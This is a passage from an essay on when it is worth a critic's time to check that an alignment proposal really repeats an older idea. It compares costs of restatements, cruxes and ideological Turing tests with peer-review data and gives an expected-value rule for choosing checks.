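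Rob Bensinger, a colleague who read Soares's draft, asked why Soares thought John Wentworth was attacking the central problem but Eric Drexler, who had proposed a language for intelligent machines, was not. Soares explained that Wentworth hoped to identify the concepts inside an AI that had already become very capable, while Drexler hoped that people using narrower systems could make the world safe before such an AI arrived. The published post includes the question and the answer. The exchange required nothing from Wentworth or Drexler, but neither had confirmed that the distinction was right.

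Soares made the most progress with Stuart Armstrong, who wants an AI's goals to adapt correctly when its understanding of the world changes. Soares couldn't work out Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he sent the section to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. At their request, he replaced his paraphrases with their own words. He remained unconvinced, and ended by restating their position as a wish for alignment to extend as far as an AI's abilities do, plus a plan for image classifiers that ask about ambiguous pictures. Readers can judge what this restatement leaves out, because Armstrong's explanation appears just above it.

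Soares wrote that with more time he would have revised every dialogue until he could pass each researcher's ideological Turing test. After editing Armstrong's section caused a delay, he decided this wasn't worth it. He called the result awkward, because the people he thought he understood had less chance to correct him. He most needed to hear from those people, since a critic who has mistaken a new proposal for an older idea usually feels sure he has understood it.

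## Deciding which checks are worth their cost

Soares stopped sending researchers his summaries because he decided the corrections weren't worth the delay. He seems to have judged this by feel, as most critics would. With rough numbers for the time and effort each check takes and the harm a false match could do, a critic can at least rule out the checks that take far too much effort and see which ones are clearly worth doing.

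### What each check costs

The table leaves out the time it takes to read the proposal, which could be a day for the 2026 paper on Scientist AI. Times marked "measured" come from recordings, those marked "reported" come from participants' memories, and those marked "estimated" are guesses based on the steps involved.

| Check | Who takes part | Critic's hours | Other people's hours | Error it catches | Error it misses |
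|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Critic and authors | 2–3 (estimated) | Under 1 for two rounds (estimated); 11 minutes in Bengio's interview (measured) | The critic has misread the proposal | The summary is so vague that it also fits the older idea |
| Separating predictions | Critic alone | About 4 to list them (estimated); weeks or months to test them (estimated) | None for the list | The old objection needs a premise that is false of the new design | The critic has misread the text the premise comes from |
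| Cruxes | Critic, preferably with the authors | 1–2 alone (estimated); over 5 in a hard conversation (reported) | About half an hour for a written answer (estimated); over 5 in a hard conversation (reported) | The verdict depends on a claim the critic never stated | The verdict depends on many small considerations |
| Ideological Turing test | Critic, one supporter who writes, one who helps with questions, 12 judges and an organiser | About 3 (estimated) | About 27 (estimated) | The critic is wrong about why supporters believe in the proposal | The judges share the critic's mistake |

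Asking authors to confirm a restatement of their proposal does little to reveal that it is really an older idea, because authors who think their idea is new will accept a summary that agrees with them. Listing the proposal's predictions works better, since if none of them are new, the proposal may well be the older idea.

The 30 hours for a Turing test include an hour for each judge and ten for the organiser. A research group that used five judges and relied on their explanations might need only 20 hours. Looking for cruxes can take far longer than the table's estimate if the two sides try to settle everything. Participants in the forecasting study spent 25 to 100 hours each, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, though they were arguing about AI risk as a whole.

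The time these checks take can be compared with the time reviewers already spend. *A billion-dollar donation* collects surveys in which journal reviewers reported an average of 8.5 hours per review in 2008, an average of 6 in 2009 and a median of 5 in 2016. *Scientific sinkhole*, a later survey, found about four hours for a first review and two for a second look. Conference reviewers seem to spend less. Reviewers for ISMIR 2021, a music research conference, reported about three hours per review, and Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, assume two hours for a proper machine learning review. The survey figures all rely on reviewers' memories, and people tend to overestimate how long they work.

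A full restatement would therefore roughly double the time a conference reviewer gives to a paper. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers, who averaged an estimated 25 to 32 reviews a year. An extra three hours on each would add about two working weeks a year, and 110 of the 120 already named workload as an obstacle to better reviews. Reviewers can't restate every paper this carefully, but they could restate the ones they are about to call old. They would still have to do this fairly often, because 67 of the 120 listed weak novelty or poor positioning against earlier work among their most frequent reasons for rejection.

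### A rule for choosing

A check is worth running when

*p* × *s* × *L* > cost

Here *p* is the chance that the match is false, *s* is the chance that the check would reveal this, and *L* is the number of hours people would lose if nobody noticed. The time counted for a check should include everyone's hours, not only the critic's.

Suppose a reviewer is about to recommend rejecting a paper as an older idea, and that *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5 and *L* is 40 hours. The 40 hours might consist of six for three new reviewers at another conference and 34 for the authors to revise and resubmit the paper. The check is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 hours. That is enough for a restatement, which takes three to four hours of everybody's time, but not for a 30-hour Turing test.

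If the restatement reveals no error, the next check is worth less. Out of 100 matches like this one, 20 would be false, and the restatement would reveal ten of them. Ten of the remaining 90 would still be false, so *p* falls to about 0.11, and a second equally good check is worth about 2.2 hours. The reviewer could use that time to write down a crux and look for the answer in the paper. Listing predictions would take an afternoon, which is too long.

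A funder deciding whether to support a research agenda has more at stake. If *L* is 2,000 hours, about one researcher's working year, the first check is worth 200 hours. If each check finds nothing, the next three are worth about 111, 59 and 30 hours. The three quicker checks are easily worth the time they take, and a full Turing test, if done last, takes about as much time as it is worth.

Those numbers overstate the value of the later checks, because they are based on the assumption that each check would catch half of the errors the earlier ones missed. Restatements and Turing tests both rely on supporters to spot the critic's mistake, so if supporters miss an error in the restatement, they may well miss it in the test too.

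The rule also ignores the harm a check can do. Authors sometimes talk a critic out of a correct match. If a restatement had a 5% chance of causing this mistake whenever the match was correct, and each such mistake also wasted 40 hours, the expected harm would be 0.8 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.6 hours. The restatement in the example would then save a net 2.4 hours on average, less than the time it takes. So the case for a full restatement is fairly weak when only 40 hours are at stake, and the critic should look for a shorter version.

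### How often a match is false

Nobody has counted false matches in alignment research, so a critic has to guess *p* from other kinds of misreading. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked claims in medical papers against the sources they cited. About 17% of the claims misrepresented the source in some way, and 8% did so seriously. A critic who says that a proposal repeats an older idea is describing two sources. If the critic had an independent 8% chance of seriously misdescribing each one, they would get at least one seriously wrong about 15% of the time. At the 17% rate for errors of any kind, this rises to 31%.

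Peer review offers closer evidence, though it is harder to interpret. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) used language models to find reviewers' points that authors disputed across 3,900 machine learning papers. They then used the meta-review, which sums up the case for the final decision, to determine who was right. By this standard, 37% of reviews contained an error, and most of the disputes came from misunderstandings or missed details. But a review makes nine or ten points on average, and the researchers classed only about 6% of distinct points as wrong, even after adding errors that showed up when reviewers contradicted one another. They would have missed any mistake that the writer of the meta-review shared.

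A 2012 survey of reviewers by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests how often hearing from authors makes a difference. About 24% of reviewers said that an author's response or a new version had changed their mind about a paper, while 68% said it had only cleared up a few questions. The rate per paper must be lower, since reviewers usually handle several. Only three of 87 authors said that most of their reviewers had not understood the paper.

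A *p* of 0.2 therefore seems reasonable for a critic who has read the proposal once. It should be higher for someone relying on a summary or an old version, and lower for someone who has found the passage where the authors discuss the older idea.

### When the circumstances change

If critics can't reach the authors, a restatement is much less effective. Even if one of the authors' colleagues checks it instead, *s* might drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and the check in the 40-hour example would then be worth only 1.6 hours. Listing predictions doesn't require the authors' help, so it becomes the first check to try.

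Anonymous review still allows some checks. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) describes how authors and reviewers at ICLR can talk on the OpenReview website during the discussion phase while both stay anonymous, so a reviewer could post a restatement there. Under ICML's reviewer instructions (2026), questions about a paper go first to the area chair, who oversees its reviews, so a reviewer could ask the chair to pass on a summary. A Turing test is usually impractical because a new submission has hardly any supporters to recruit.

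Having a language model write the restatement saves time but can defeat the purpose of the check. If the model's summary is accurate but the reviewer has misunderstood the paper, the authors will approve the summary and the reviewer will go on believing that the paper is about tool AI. Reviewers should write their own version first and use a model only to look for differences, if the rules allow it. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), one of the conference's two policies forbids any such use, and the other allows models to help reviewers understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers had broken the rules they had agreed to.

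A large audience raises *L* quickly. If a popular post wastes 15 minutes for each of 2,000 readers, the loss is 500 hours, and a check with the same *p* and *s* is worth 50 hours. By their own estimates, Habryka and Hadfield-Menell together spent roughly 100 hours on CIRL. A loss of that size would have justified ten hours of checking before a critic published anything.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose time is at stake. In the 40-hour example, the reviewer loses nothing by being wrong, so a selfish reviewer would never check, but the authors would spend an hour to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 34 hours. With forum comments, a check can take more of the author's time than it is worth. Suppose 50 commenters each want an author to correct a summary, and a false match in any one comment would waste five hours. Each check is worth half an hour but could take the author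 up to an hour. The author should turn down most of these requests and publish a comparison with the older idea instead. If that took four hours and halved *p* for all 50 commenters, it would save about 25 hours.

### Who should pay

Arbuzov and his co-authors propose that a conference give full reviews only to the top 30% of submissions. An AI first drafts a summary of each paper's problem, idea, claimed result and evidence, which the paper's authors correct in about 30 minutes. Each submission also names one of its authors as a reader, and these readers rank the summaries in sets of ten. The full reviews include checking the claimed novelty against earlier work. In a simulation, this process took 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six and chose good papers more reliably.

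Like the rule above, this reserves time-consuming reading for cases where a decision depends on it. It could still be bad for papers that resemble older ideas. Twenty readers who each spent six minutes on a summary of Scientist AI might all think of tool AI, and the paper would get no written review to show its authors why it had failed. The simulation can't show this harm, because Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever readers' judgements have in common, including their shared mistakes.

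Journals and conferences could also reward reviewers. The Alignment Journal pays them, and *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes formal accreditation. Either reward would help most if reviewers had to earn it by doing the work that catches false matches, such as citing the older source and answering the authors' corrections.

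In April 2026 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked its team how to evaluate work on AI governance and safety quickly enough to be useful. In the replies, collected in its *Response Synthesis* (2026), AI researcher Lorenzo Pacchiardi suggested booking reviewers' time before choosing a paper, paying more, and aiming at "very specific cruxes", so that a reviewer could be useful in a single hour. David Reinstein, who runs the organisation, replied that the idea seemed great and that he had discussed it before.

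One-hour reviews would suit alignment proposals well if somebody has already found the crux and the reviewer already knows the proposal. An expert on neural networks could probably say quite a lot in an hour about whether an agent's search would find the predictor's confident errors, but only if they had already read the 2026 paper. Critics may have to commission such reviews from somewhere other than The Unjournal, since most of its team didn't want to expand into technical AI safety.

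The same discussion shows why a team should consult the author before paying for a review. The team was considering evaluating the philosopher Toby Ord's argument about the limits of scaling up reinforcement learning in AI training. Many readers took him to mean that the method had nearly reached its limit. Ord then explained that he expected AI progress to continue at about 70% of its earlier speed unless something else made up the difference. A reviewer paid to spend an hour on the stronger claim would have tested something Ord didn't believe.

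For a funding decision, the funder should pay for the check, because its money is at stake and an hour of an expert's time costs little by comparison. When reviewers want to reject a paper because its idea is old, the journal or conference should pay them for the extra work of checking. Authors can reasonably give an hour of their time for free, but not to every critic who asks.

### An order of work for three readers

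A forum commenter with 20 minutes should aim to ask a good question:

1. Spend five minutes finding the current version and any place where the authors discuss the older idea.
2. Spend five minutes completing the sentence "I would stop treating this as the older idea if ...".
3. Spend five minutes searching the proposal for that condition.
4. Use the rest to post the comparison as a question, naming the version and the passage.

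A conference reviewer with a few hours has to write a summary anyway. Adding the paper's main assumptions and a sentence on how it differs from the older idea might take only another half hour. The reviewer should do this before choosing a score, then open the older source and check whether the standard objection depends on a premise that the new paper denies, which could take an hour. If the two ideas still seem to match, the review should cite the source, identify the premise that decides whether the objection applies, and ask the authors what the comparison has missed. The reviewer should also set aside half an hour for their reply. A reviewer who has run out of time can mention the resemblance as a concern and base the score on something else.

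A funder judging a research agenda can go further. Grant reviewers already vary enormously in the time they take. In *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, 30% of 258 reviewers reported four to six hours per proposal, panel meetings included, and 27% reported ten or more. A sensible order would be:

1. Write down the decision and what would change it. The Unjournal does something similar in its Pivotal Questions project, where it asks organisations which questions matter most for their funding and policy choices, then commissions evaluations of research that bears on them.
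2. Agree a restatement with the authors.
3. List the old objections and the predictions that separate the two ideas.
4. Find the cruxes and pay a different expert for an hour on each of the two or three that matter most.
5. Run a Turing test if the funder's advisers still disagree about what the proposal is, or a small experiment if they disagree about whether it works.

The experiment can be worth a lot of time when the grant is large. At $200,000 per researcher per year, LawZero's $35 million would pay for 350,000 hours of work. If a false match put a tenth of that at risk, a check with the earlier values of *p* and *s* would be worth 3,500 hours. That should be plenty for a first test on small predictors.

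### When to stop and what to report

A critic should stop when the next check would take more effort than it is worth, or when no result would change the decision. If a paper's main proof is wrong, for example, the reviewer will reject it whether or not the idea is old, so a false match would do little harm and the reviewer can leave the comparison out. A critic who finds that a match is false should also stop checking it and spend the remaining time on whether the new proposal works.

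Most critics will skip at least one check, and they should say which one and why. A note beside each summary is more useful than a general apology like Soares's. A reviewer of Scientist AI could write:

> I compared the July 2026 paper with Karnofsky's 2012 essay on tool AI. I did not have time before the deadline to ask the authors to check my summary. My comparison assumes that the system is safe only while people keep it from acting. If that is wrong, the comparison does not apply.

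The authors can answer that in one sentence.
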